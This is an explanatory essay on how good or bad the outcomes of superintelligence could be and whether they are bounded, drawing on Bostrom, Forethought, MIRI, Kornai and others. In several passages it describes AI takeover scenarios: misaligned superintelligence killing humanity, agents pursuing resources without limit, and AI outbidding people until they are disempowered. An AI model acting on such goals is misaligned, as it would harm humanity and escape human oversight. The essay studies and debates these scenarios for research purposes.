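# How good or bad the outcome of superintelligence could be for humanity, and whether there are limits

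## What a bound on outcomes means

Superintelligence usually means an AI system, or a group of systems, that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. Writers disagree about whether its consequences would be good or bad, and about how good or bad they could get. The best outcome might be a richer and healthier version of the present, or something billions of times more valuable. The worst might be human extinction, or something even worse. In this debate, a bound is a limit that outcomes cannot pass. An upper bound limits how good they can be, and a lower bound limits how bad they can be. Someone can believe in both bounds, only one, or neither.

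Whether there is a limit to how bad the outcome could be affects what people should do now. If the worst possible outcome is a disaster from which humanity recovers, then trial and error is a sensible way to develop AI. If there is no such limit, even a small chance of a terrible outcome may outweigh a large chance of a good one.

### The terms of the debate

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the worry is about premature extinction. Humans might also give way to successors, evolved or artificial, who are just as intelligent and sentient and live well, and from an impartial point of view that need not be a catastrophe. But a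 dictatorship that kept the whole world miserable forever would seem about as bad as extinction even though the species survived, which is why the definition includes the loss of potential.

Disempowerment is a state in which humans survive but no longer have meaningful influence over what happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate endpoint from extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and says it could coexist with material prosperity. Disempowerment also comes in degrees. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls it relative when people keep their wealth and purchasing power but their share of economic influence shrinks, and absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich on paper, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land,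 energy and raw materials.

Lock-in is a state of values, institutions, power or the environment that has become effectively permanent. Regimes have so far depended on supporters who age, waver and die. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares AI to the constitutions and scriptures that helped political and religious orders survive for centuries because people could copy the texts unchanged. With AI, a ruler could in effect store and copy the whole regime. Lock-in can also happen without anyone outside the inner circle noticing. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that AI has made impossible to overthrow, where a resistance movement still hopes for liberation because, given what it knows, that hope is rational.

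Path dependence is weaker. It means early events have a lasting influence on where a process ends up, even when later conditions are the same. The standard typewriter keyboard outlived the typewriter because people had already learned it, but they can still change it.

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2012), puts forward the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is equally useful for silly and noble goals. One of Bostrom's examples is an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone puts no lower bound on outcomes, because a highly intelligent system could have a goal that leaves no room for people.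 But Bostrom claims only that such combinations are logically possible, not that developers will probably build them.

An agent with a modest goal may still have large effects, because it may pursue instrumental goals. These are things, such as resources or continued operation, that an agent seeks because they help with almost any final goal. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose only purpose is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could always use more resources to check that there were really 32 and that they met the specification, and then to verify those checks. Each further test adds less, but as long as the agent can get resources without giving anything up and has nothing better to do, it has a reason to keep acquiring them.

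### Three questions about limits

The question "Is there a limit to how good or bad things could get?" can be about what is physically possible, what is likely, or how much value an outcome has. People often confuse these. Asking all three about one imagined future, such as a society of free and happy people who have settled the whole Milky Way, helps to tell them apart.

Whether this is possible depends on physics and engineering. The research organisation Forethought thinks settling other star systems looks feasible if humanity survives, and its *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) even calls it likely. Physics limits a civilisation starting from Earth to part of the universe, but one galaxy is well within that limit.

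An outcome can be physically possible and still never happen. Aaronson and Barak's *Five Worlds of AI* describes a scenario called "AI-Fizzle", in which the costs of better and more reliable AI rise so steeply that humans remain the cheaper option for most jobs. The effect on society would then be limited "for both good and bad", even though no law of nature forbids a better or worse outcome. People might also become able to settle the galaxy and choose not to.

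Suppose a society spreads across one galaxy and puts its resources to good use. Two people could agree on every fact about this society and still disagree enormously about its worth. Humanity could affect some 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, the society would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, according to Forethought. If value instead levels off towards a ceiling, and the ceiling is about as low as ordinary moral intuition suggests, the society may already be close to it.

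People can disagree in this way even about futures that don't involve other galaxies. Aaronson and Barak remark that some people might call a given AI future a success on the scale of the industrial revolution while others call it a dystopia, much as people disagree about today's civilisation.

Inferring what is likely from what is possible, without further argument, leads to mistakes. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that almost all ways of organising matter fail to produce a working car, but that it would be foolish to conclude that General Motors is unlikely to produce one. In the same way, almost all possible arrangements of matter and energy may be worthless, but we can infer little from this about which arrangements people, or AI systems built by people, will choose. The opposite mistake is to treat a description of a possible route to disaster as a forecast.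 *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes roughly this criticism of accounts of gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one decision after another and nobody pushes back, and considers such forecasts rather unlikely.

The word "bounded" has three senses. Outcomes are physically bounded if the laws of nature or logic rule out anything beyond a certain point. They are practically bounded if more extreme outcomes are possible but very improbable. They are bounded in value if goodness or badness approaches a ceiling or floor no matter how many resources or lives one adds. A finite supply of matter and energy may well imply a maximum value too, but that maximum could be too high to affect any decision.

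### A scale of outcomes and its zero point

A scale makes claims about limits easier to compare. The scale below follows Forethought in giving extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future the value 1. The positions of the two forms of disempowerment are only approximate, because moral views differ most about outcomes in the middle of the scale.

| Place on the scale | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|
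| Below 0 | A world worse than an empty one, such as vast numbers of beings in lasting agony |
| 0 | Extinction, with no morally valuable successors |
| Near 0, possibly below it | Absolute disempowerment: people survive but struggle to meet basic needs |
| Above 0, by a disputed amount | Relative disempowerment: people live comfortably but steer nothing |
| Higher, by a disputed amount | A free and prosperous civilisation that is small or has some serious moral flaw |
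| 1 | The best feasible future |

The scores come from comparing gambles. A future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Futures worse than extinction get negative scores in the same way. A future scores −2 if a gamble with a one-third chance of it and a two-thirds chance of the best feasible future is exactly as good as certain extinction, because (1/3 × −2) + (2/3 × 1) = 0, which is extinction's score. The method only works for moral views that can rank every pair of prospects, which is a strong requirement that some views don't meet.

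The top of this scale is also not an upper bound. Forethought defines the best feasible future as one at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A score of 1 therefore means an extraordinarily good future relative to what is likely, and physics might permit a better one.

Where a scenario falls on the scale depends on a moral judgement as well as on what happens in the scenario. *Possible Futures*, by the blogger Borretti (2026), maps where AI might lead, with branches for questions such as whether people manage to give AI their own values. On one branch, "Orion's Arm", they fail, but the superintelligence mostly leaves humans alone and departs for another star. Someone who mainly wants people on Earth to live well could score this close to 1, while someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources might score it barely above 0, because almost all the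 resources within reach now belong to the superintelligence.

Setting extinction at zero is partly a convention, like the zero of the Celsius scale. Moving the zero does not change the order of outcomes or the differences between them, and it cannot create or remove a bound, but it does change every statement about proportions. Suppose extinction scores 0, a comfortable but powerless humanity 0.1 and the best future 1. If the zero moves down to a hellish world that used to score −10, these scores become 10, 10.1 and 11. The powerless humanity had a tenth of the value of the best future, and now appears to have about 92 per cent of it. Phrases such as "nearly worthless" or "most of the value" therefore mean little unless the reader knows where the zero is. Greaves defines the value of humanity's future as a difference, the value that would be lost if humanity went immediately and painlessly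 extinct, and so does not need to assume that any zero point is special.

It also matters whether a future can be worth less than extinction, which is set at zero here. Suppose survival brings a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 0.5 and a 10 per cent chance of one worth −10. The expected value of survival is then 0.45 minus 1, or −0.55, which is worse than extinction even though things would very probably go well. If no future could be worth less than zero, the expected value of survival could not be lower than that of extinction.

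Not everyone agrees that extinction would be very bad, or bad at all. Greaves lists views that give strong priority to reducing suffering, views on which it is unclear whether people who never come to exist have lost anything, and the view that humans harm other species so much that the world would be better without them. For people who hold these views, extinction is a poor measure of catastrophe, though they may fear permanent tyranny as much as anyone.

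### The method of bounds

*Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai, 2014) argues that we can sometimes draw firm conclusions despite this uncertainty if we accept less precise ones. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with at least human-level general ability.) The paper's "method of bounds" is to look for a simple argument that a system cannot do more than a certain amount, rather than predict exactly what it will do.

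He illustrates this with a library of 1,000 books, of which you want to keep the best 500. You plan to find them by checking every possible selection of 500. A 2 GHz processor that needs one cycle to score a selection and another to compare it with the best so far can check a billion selections per second. Is that fast enough?

A crude estimate of the number of selections is enough, and it is easier to work out than the exact count. Each book is either in or out, so there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible selections. They come in 1,001 sizes, from no books to the full thousand, and no size allows more selections than 500 does. The number of 500-book selections is therefore greater than the average per size, which is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ divided by 1,001, or about 10²⁹⁸. More generally, the number of ways to choose n things from 2n is greater than 4ⁿ/(2n + 1).

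At a billion selections per second, the search would take more than 10²⁸⁹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A processor performing one operation in every Planck time, which Kornai takes as the fastest possible speed, would still need about 10²⁵⁴ seconds. Adding more processors would not help, because by one physicist's estimate the entire universe can perform only about 10¹²⁰ operations. The true number of selections is about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹, roughly 25 times the crude estimate, but the difference does not change the conclusion.

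However, this result rules out exhaustive search, but not other ways of reaching the goal. If a collection's worth is the sum of the worth of its books, any phone could instantly rank the books and keep the top 500. A superintelligence would presumably look for such a shortcut. Kornai's other example is stronger. No agent can square the circle with ruler and compass, however intelligent it is and whatever method it uses, because mathematicians have proved that the construction does not exist. But the proof does not apply to an agent that can use other tools.

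Short arguments are preferable because mistakes are easier to miss in long, intricate proofs. Kornai counts three errors that went unnoticed for years in mathematics and physics, among at most three million published papers, and concludes that the reasoning in these fields goes wrong at least once in a million papers. That rate is excellent for scholarship but too high for a guarantee on which human survival depends, where he wants no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations.

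Kornai hopes to establish a "one-sided bound" in this way. The library estimate is one-sided because it shows a minimum number of selections but not how much larger the number is. His proposed bound on AI would limit the harm, using a moral argument that he hopes to turn into a formal proof. It would leave open whether the good AI might do has a low limit, a high limit or none.

### Five positions

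On the all-or-nothing view, likely futures are either near the best possible or close to worthless, with little in between. Others think that greater intelligence can change only so much, which would limit both the benefits and the damage. Some, including Kornai, expect reason itself to restrain a superintelligence and so limit the harm it does. Others hope that indifference would limit the harm, because humans would be too insignificant for a superintelligence to bother destroying. Writers on s-risks, which are risks of suffering far greater than all that has occurred on Earth so far, dispute any such limit and argue that outcomes can be far worse than extinction.

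## The view that the future will be either near the best possible or nearly worthless

If the all-or-nothing view is right, making a good future a few per cent better achieves very little, and almost all the value at stake depends on whether humanity gets a good future at all.

### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Bostrom argued in 2003 that some utilitarians should treat the reduction of existential risk as "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed a rule he named Maxipok, under which anyone acting out of impartial concern should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He considered the idea of existential risk most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if many equally plausible scenarios vary continuously in how good they are.

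Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the assumption behind the rule Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, human-originating life will probably add either close to zero value to the universe or some very high amount, with little chance of anything in between, and nothing people do can move the outcome outside those two ranges.

A formula shows why this matters. For any action, let P be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. If a catastrophe is worth roughly zero, the expected value of the future is P × K. Now compare the action (P₁ and K₁) with a baseline of wasting the same time or money (P₀ and K₀). The gain splits into two parts:

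gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The part before the plus sign, which Forethought calls existential impact, comes from making catastrophe less likely. The part after it, which Forethought calls trajectory impact, comes from improving the future that follows. If Dichotomy is true, no action changes K by much, so trajectory impact is always small and Maxipok is good advice.

In Forethought's test case, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. Governments can cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero by forming a strong world government. But this government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. The chance of survival therefore rises from P₀ = 0.99 to P₁ = 1, while the value of the future if we survive falls from K₀ = 1 to K₁ = 0.95.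 The existential impact is 0.01 × 1, or +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × −0.05, or −0.05. Overall, the world government makes things worse by 0.04, even though forming it is the right choice under Maxipok. On these assumptions, it would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5 per cent.

The example depends on the figure of 5 per cent, which Forethought made up. When Forethought posted a short version of the paper, *Against Maxipok*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most of the bad things that could become locked in would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been. If permanent authoritarian control is one of them, it would reduce the future's value by over 90 per cent, not 5. It would then be an existential catastrophe, and governments following Maxipok would reject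 it.

The same reader pointed out that Bostrom called Maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. A rule of thumb should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, so one counterexample can't refute it. Another reader thought Maxipok had a political advantage, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in.

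### The all-or-nothing view of AI

Some people apply the same view to AI. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* rejects this view and gives a deliberately simplified version of the story common on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. In this version, someone builds an incredibly powerful AI fairly soon. If nobody has solved the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people want it to, everyone dies. If somebody has solved it and used the solution, the result is roughly utopia.

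The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, makes the best-known case for the bad outcome. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, citing AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human in three days. It also argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that they would very probably be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. MIRI therefore expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding and methods, but thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it.

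None of this implies that a future with aligned AI would be close to the best possible. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has said more about how close it might come. He and a colleague, Rob Bensinger, sorted outcomes into seven kinds, and Soares estimated how likely each would be in several scenarios. The last column below converts the odds he gave for the scenario in which humans never build superintelligence and no aliens interfere. He described his numbers as rough and off the cuff.

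| Outcome | Meaning | Probability if humans manage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty Good | Worse, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with plenty of conscious experience | 7% |
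| Unconscious Meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0% |

"Weak Utopia" covers an enormous range, so it is unclear how far these estimates support the all-or-nothing view, even though the two utopias get 82 per cent and "Pretty Good" gets almost nothing. Soares also thinks that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse than using a fully aligned one. Many of his Weak Utopias might therefore have less than a hundredth of the value of the best future, and so fall near the bottom of the 0-to-1 scale.

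Soares's ranking includes outcomes between the two extremes. He thinks humans without superintelligence would do drastically worse than humans with a friendly one. A random alien species would plausibly do drastically worse than those unaided humans, and the AI that humanity is now on course to build would do drastically worse than the aliens. He expects the future to be near one extreme or the other only because he doesn't expect humanity to stay in between. He sees no plausible way for people to avoid ever building superintelligence, and he expects it, by default, to turn the reachable universe into a valueless wasteland.

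### Convergence on good futures

Bostrom has suggested one reason to expect outcomes to cluster near the best possible: many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. Forethought compares this to gravity, where a planet either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Similarly, any society good enough to reach 1 per cent of the possible value might go on to reach 90 per cent.

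Societies could converge because people work out what is morally right and act on it. Competition between cultures could also push every society into the same form, which might not be a good one.

An economic argument supports the more hopeful version. People's desire for things for themselves tends to level off as they get richer, but their desire to do good may not, since there is always more good to do. Suppose someone gets 1,000 × ln(x) units of satisfaction from spending x dollars on themselves, and one unit from each dollar they spend on doing good. They will spend their first $1,000 on themselves, because until then each extra dollar satisfies them more that way, and everything after that on doing good. With a fortune of $1 million, they would spend 99.9 per cent of it on doing good. If people in the future are extremely rich, they could devote nearly all their resources to doing good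 even if their desire to do so is weak.

Forethought objects that some selfish desires may never level off, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect as many galaxies as possible. It also points out that one person can satisfy the desire to be the richest person alive, but if many people have it, they can compete for resources without end. It adds that people who sincerely want to do good may be wrong about what is good and, for example, build endless temples to their god.

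One forum reader replied to the last objection that if people want to do whatever is right but are unsure what that is, theorems about rational agreement suggest their opinions will converge as they pool their information. This would not work for two people who simply want different things, such as one who wants to help chickens and one who wants to help cows, because no fact would settle their dispute. But the best-known of these theorems, by the mathematician Robert Aumann, assumes that everyone starts with the same prior probabilities, and people with different moral outlooks may not. People could also agree on the wrong answer, and the future might then be worth little.

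Forethought's main counterexample to convergence is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world and has no rivals, so competition can't push them towards anything. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. If learning it would make them want to do it, they could choose never to find out. The value of such a future could be almost anything, depending on what one person happens to want. This shows that convergence isn't inevitable. To judge whether it is unlikely, we would also need to know how likely anyone is to gain that much power and how they would probably use it.

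### How much better the best use of resources could be

Another argument for two peaks doesn't depend on convergence. Forethought uses "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that generates as much pleasure as possible from each joule of energy. If valorium is thousands of times better than nearly everything else people are likely to make, a future full of it is enormously good, and almost any other future is worth close to nothing by comparison.

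Forethought calls this claim "the extremity of the best". The claim is true if the likely uses of resources that do some good, excluding those near the very top, are on average less than a thousandth as valuable as the most efficient uses.

Some people say a few of their experiences were far better than all the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the happiness he felt during his epileptic attacks. The philosopher MacAskill (2025) suspects in his essay series *Better Futures* that both were exaggerating. In a survey that asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense, more than half said the top one was at least twice as intense, and many gave much higher ratios. This is some evidence for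 extreme differences, but the survey asked only about the top two experiences, and it would take ten doublings in a row to reach a factor of a thousand.

Research on perception provides evidence on the other side. Perceived brightness and loudness rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount. Pleasant feelings may follow a similar pattern, but perhaps only within one kind of experience and not between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding one baby is vastly better than eating ice cream.

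Forethought also offers a choice between two options. The first is ten years that are continuously as good as the best moments of your life so far. The second is three days of the best experience possible for any being, with the rest of the ten years neither good nor bad. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so if you prefer the first option, you don't think the best possible experience is more than about 1,200 times as good as your best moments. Forethought thinks most people would choose the first option or be unsure, though it admits that we may just lack imagination.

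Evolution gives a reason to take that worry seriously. A predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing in a minute, but nothing can improve those chances as much in the same time. This may be why terrible pain is much easier to cause in humans than great joy. Beings with a different evolutionary history might be capable of joy as intense as our worst pain. Even so, the value obtainable from a given amount of resources is probably limited, because physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can perform.

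Forethought remains agnostic about how good the best could be. The evidence above also mostly assumes that experience is what matters. If friendship or the appreciation of beauty has value of its own, it is hard to see how we could find out whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

The claim also matters for AI that gets human values only partly right. A comment on *P(utopia) is more important than P(doom)* argues that, in utilitarian terms, a partly utilitarian AI could be only a few times less valuable than a fully utilitarian one. If so, imperfect alignment could lead to a middling future. But if the extremity of the best is true, an AI that spreads its resources over quite good things loses nearly all the possible value, unless it spends a decent share on the very best thing.

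A third argument for two peaks is that value might have a low ceiling, which most surviving societies would come close to.

### Divided resources and moral uncertainty

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of the future. Suppose people who want to produce it control 30 per cent of the galaxies within reach, and everyone else produces almost nothing of value by comparison. The future would then score about 0.3, and with other shares it could score anything from 0 to 1. Individuals could also divide their own resources between valorium and other things. Forethought thinks a division of space between groups might last, because a group could probably defend a star system even against a much stronger attacker.

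One reader of *Against Maxipok* argued that division could actually support Dichotomy. With a huge number of independent territories, the good and bad ones would average out, so most surviving futures would have about the same total value. This average would be hard to change, so the priority would be to avoid extinction before the territories separate. The argument works if the differences between territories are independent, but they may all inherit the same mistake, for instance if every group relies on AI systems trained in the same way. Averaging would not remove a shared mistake, and people could still do a lot of good by correcting it before the groups separate. The value of most surviving futures might also cluster around 0.2 rather than near 1.

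Uncertainty about all these questions makes the overall forecast less two-peaked. If you think there is a 50 per cent chance that Dichotomy is true and every future scores either 0 or 1, and a 50 per cent chance that all scores from 0 to 1 are equally likely, then your probability of a score between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. That is too high to describe as "little in between".

A defender of Dichotomy could answer that if the best futures are far more valuable on the theories that support Dichotomy, those theories should count for more in our decisions, even if they are less likely to be true. But the same reasoning can give the most weight to the least likely theories. Suppose you give an 89 per cent probability to the best use of resources being worth 10 units, a 10 per cent probability to 1,000 units and a 1 per cent probability to 100,000 units. These contribute 8.9, 100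 and 1,000 units to the expected value, so the least likely theory matters most. If you add a theory with a 0.1 per cent probability on which the best use is worth ten billion units, it outweighs all the others together. Forethought thinks this process has no natural stopping point, and that this counts against comparing theories in this way.

Maxipok also has a possible defence that doesn't depend on Dichotomy. Perhaps the effects of anything short of extinction, even a world dictatorship, eventually fade. Forethought rejects this because it thinks some values and institutions could become permanent this century. Even if the claim were true, it would support the narrower rule of ensuring that a civilisation originating from humans survives. An AI civilisation that had killed everyone would satisfy that rule, so the rule would not favour work on aligning AI.

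### No easy eutopia

Forethought rejects Dichotomy, but it argues in *No Easy Eutopia* that very few of the futures humanity might drift into would be even mostly great. It calls a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and a eutopia if it has at least 90 per cent.

Its example is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Many people would think this is about as good as a future could get. But it could have a serious moral flaw that its inhabitants don't notice. They may own digital minds and treat them like other software, which leaves those minds much worse off than they could have been. Every alternative also seems to be a disaster on some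 reasonable moral view. If digital minds get the vote, their fast-growing population could soon control society, which some people would see as the loss of what mattered most. A future full of blissful machines would be superb if pleasure is all that matters, but a terrible waste if knowledge and friendship matter too.

One way to model this view is to multiply a future's scores on the things that matter instead of averaging them. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on five of them, but only 0.03 on a sixth. The average is 0.78, but the product is about 0.02, so the one low score eliminates almost all the value.

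Forethought's toy model calculates the value of a future by multiplying five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The expected value is about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48 and one at the 75th percentile only 0.034, so three-quarters of futures are worth no more than about 7 per cent of one at the 99.9th percentile. The distribution has one peak near zero, not two, and a long tail that thins out towards 1. Someone can therefore believe that most futures are nearly worthless compared with the best and still reject Dichotomy.

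The real factors may not be independent, because a society that handles one moral question well may be better at handling the others. People could also aim for eutopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but powered flight is common because engineers worked towards it.

If eutopia is hard to reach, improving the futures in which humanity survives may be more useful than making survival more likely. MacAskill gives an example in which humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and the future, if humanity survives, has 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would raise the chance of that future by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2 per cent of the best feasible value (0.2 × 0.1). Raising the future's value to 100 per cent, with the chance of survival still at 80 per cent, would gain 72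 per cent (0.8 × 0.9), which is 36 times as much. Raising its value from 10 to just 12.5 per cent would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

These figures are close to MacAskill's views, but the result depends heavily on them. Someone closer to MIRI's position might think humanity has only a 10 per cent chance of survival but would achieve 90 per cent of the possible value if it survived. Perfect survival would then add 81 per cent of the possible value (0.9 × 0.9), while perfect flourishing would add only 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). The two improvements are equally valuable when the chance of survival equals the share of the possible value that survivors can expect.

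The calculation also compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his approach is that flourishing may be much harder to influence than survival, and he concludes only that the two deserve roughly similar priority. One reason to favour flourishing is that a world that only just avoids extinction is probably badly coordinated. Its future may therefore be worth less than average, which would make saving it less valuable than the simple arithmetic implies.

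*Beyond Maxipok* takes a middle position, arguing that avoiding existential risk is necessary but not sufficient for a very good long-term future, and that if humanity does reach a great outcome, a good process of reflection will almost certainly have helped. One forum reader similarly suggested that if resources are divided, the share allocated by such a process might come close to its full value, but was pessimistic about the rest.

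### Evidence that could decide between the two pictures

Dichotomy is a strong claim because it requires that no action can lead to a middling future. One reliable way of reaching such a future would refute it. A weaker version, in which middling futures are possible but rare, is harder to test.

Researchers could test what happens when alignment goes slightly wrong by training AI systems with progressively larger errors in their goals, giving them increasing freedom to act, and seeing whether the results worsen gradually or suddenly collapse. A gradual decline would favour the view that outcomes span a continuous range. However, results from today's systems might not carry over to a superintelligence, and Soares doubts that a misaligned one would share much of what humans value.

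Convergence is easier to study. Researchers could give groups of people with different moral views the same information and plenty of time to discuss it, then check whether their views move closer together and whether they give up anything to act on them. AI systems could take part in similar experiments, but agreement among systems trained on the same texts would be weaker evidence of convergence.

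Better measurements of how intense experiences are, especially across different kinds of experience, would help to test the extremity of the best. They would not settle the question for people who think that things besides the intensity of experience also matter.

The number of groups that end up controlling advanced AI and the resources of space may be the easiest thing to observe. If one group controls everything, the outcome could be excellent, worthless or anything in between, depending on what that group wants. If many groups with different values each keep a share of control, both extremes become less likely.

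## The view that greater intelligence can change only so much

People who expect either utopia or extinction usually assume that a superintelligence could do almost anything physics allows. If its abilities were more limited, both outcomes would be less likely. For example, an AI that can't foresee how an economy will react to a reform can't perfect the economy, and would also struggle to wreck it deliberately.

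### Easy tasks and tasks with a low ceiling

In *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023), the researchers Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson consider the most powerful mind possible, which has unlimited computing power and memory but must obey the laws of physics. No weaker AI can do anything that this mind can't.

Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why a superintelligence might be hardly better than a person at a given task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, where a careful player never loses. Or it may be so hard that nobody can do it well, however intelligent they are, like predicting the numbers in a fair lottery. They accept that a superintelligence could far surpass humans at many other tasks, so how much it could change humanity's future depends largely on which kind of task matters most.

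One reader objected that their post conflates two different claims. The reader argued that it will eventually be possible to build an AI that does whatever 10 trillion unusually smart people could do working together at 100 times human speed. That AI would be far more capable than humanity, though not omniscient. In a contest, all that matters is being better than the other side, which is why chess programs can beat every human player without playing perfect chess.

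### Searches that grow exponentially

Kornai's library, where trying every selection of books would take far longer than the age of the universe, is an example of a search whose time grows exponentially. Wojtowicz (2024) proves in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* that persuasion can involve such a search. A persuader wants to choose, from the facts they know, some that will raise a listener's belief in a claim above a certain level. This is difficult because each fact can change what the others mean. In a trial, evidence that the defendant was at the scene helps the prosecution until the jury learns that he works there.

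With 30 facts there are about a billion possible selections, which a computer checking a billion per second can get through in about one second. With 60 facts it would take about 37 years, and with 90 it would take 39 billion years, almost three times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more facts in the same time.

There may be a cleverer method than checking every selection, but Wojtowicz shows that the problem is "NP-complete". This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed solution. It also means that a fast method of finding solutions in every case would give fast methods for a huge family of other problems for which computer scientists have sought one for decades without success. Most of them think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. This question, known as P versus NP, was still open in late November 2026, according to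 Yam News.

Even if no fast method exists, the proof is about the worst cases, and many real cases are easy. Wojtowicz points out that if each fact is a separate measurement that supports one side or the other, the persuader can pick the ones that support their side. An approximate solution is also often good enough. Delivery companies face a similarly hard problem in finding the shortest route through hundreds of addresses, and they accept one that is slightly longer. Approximation doesn't help when only the exact answer works, as with an encryption key.

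Mathematics is a good test because an almost correct proof is not a proof. AI has helped settle famous open problems, even though finding proofs of limited length is NP-complete, which might have suggested that such problems would stay out of reach. In May 2026, The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, researchers using an AI model called Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026)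 reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

These results are consistent with the theory, but they show that it is little help in identifying which particular problems are out of reach, because a problem that has defeated people for a century may still have a shortcut. They also make one 2023 suggestion outdated. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* suggested that it may be better to think of AI systems as tools for imitating and passing on human culture until they gain certain missing abilities. Greater intelligence still can't solve problems that mathematicians have proved to be impossible. No AI will square the circle with ruler and compass, or write a program that can tell for every possible program whether it will ever stop. The second of these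 limits matters mainly for attempts to control AI.

### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Heninger and Johnson use chaos as their main example of a low limit on what intelligence can achieve. In a chaotic system, a small error about the present grows exponentially and soon makes predictions badly wrong. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the time of year.

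Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day and starts at 1/1,024 of the size that would make the forecast useless. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the forecast is useful for ten days. Each extra day requires the original measurements to be twice as precise, so they would have to be 1,024 times more precise for the forecast to be useful for 20 days, and about a million times more precise for 30 days.

If measurements located each parcel of air to within the width of an atom instead of a kilometre, they would be ten trillion times more precise, but the forecast would extend only 43 days further. At about that scale, quantum mechanics starts to limit what anyone can measure. A superintelligence could forecast somewhat further ahead by improving the equations and the instruments. But it could not recover information that nobody was able to collect, and none of AI's achievements in 2026 affects this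 limit.

It is less clear how much this limit on prediction matters. A superintelligence could still predict averages, as people do when they say that July will be warmer than January, although in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably. It could also look for plans that work without a forecast, as people do when they build roofs without knowing when it will rain.

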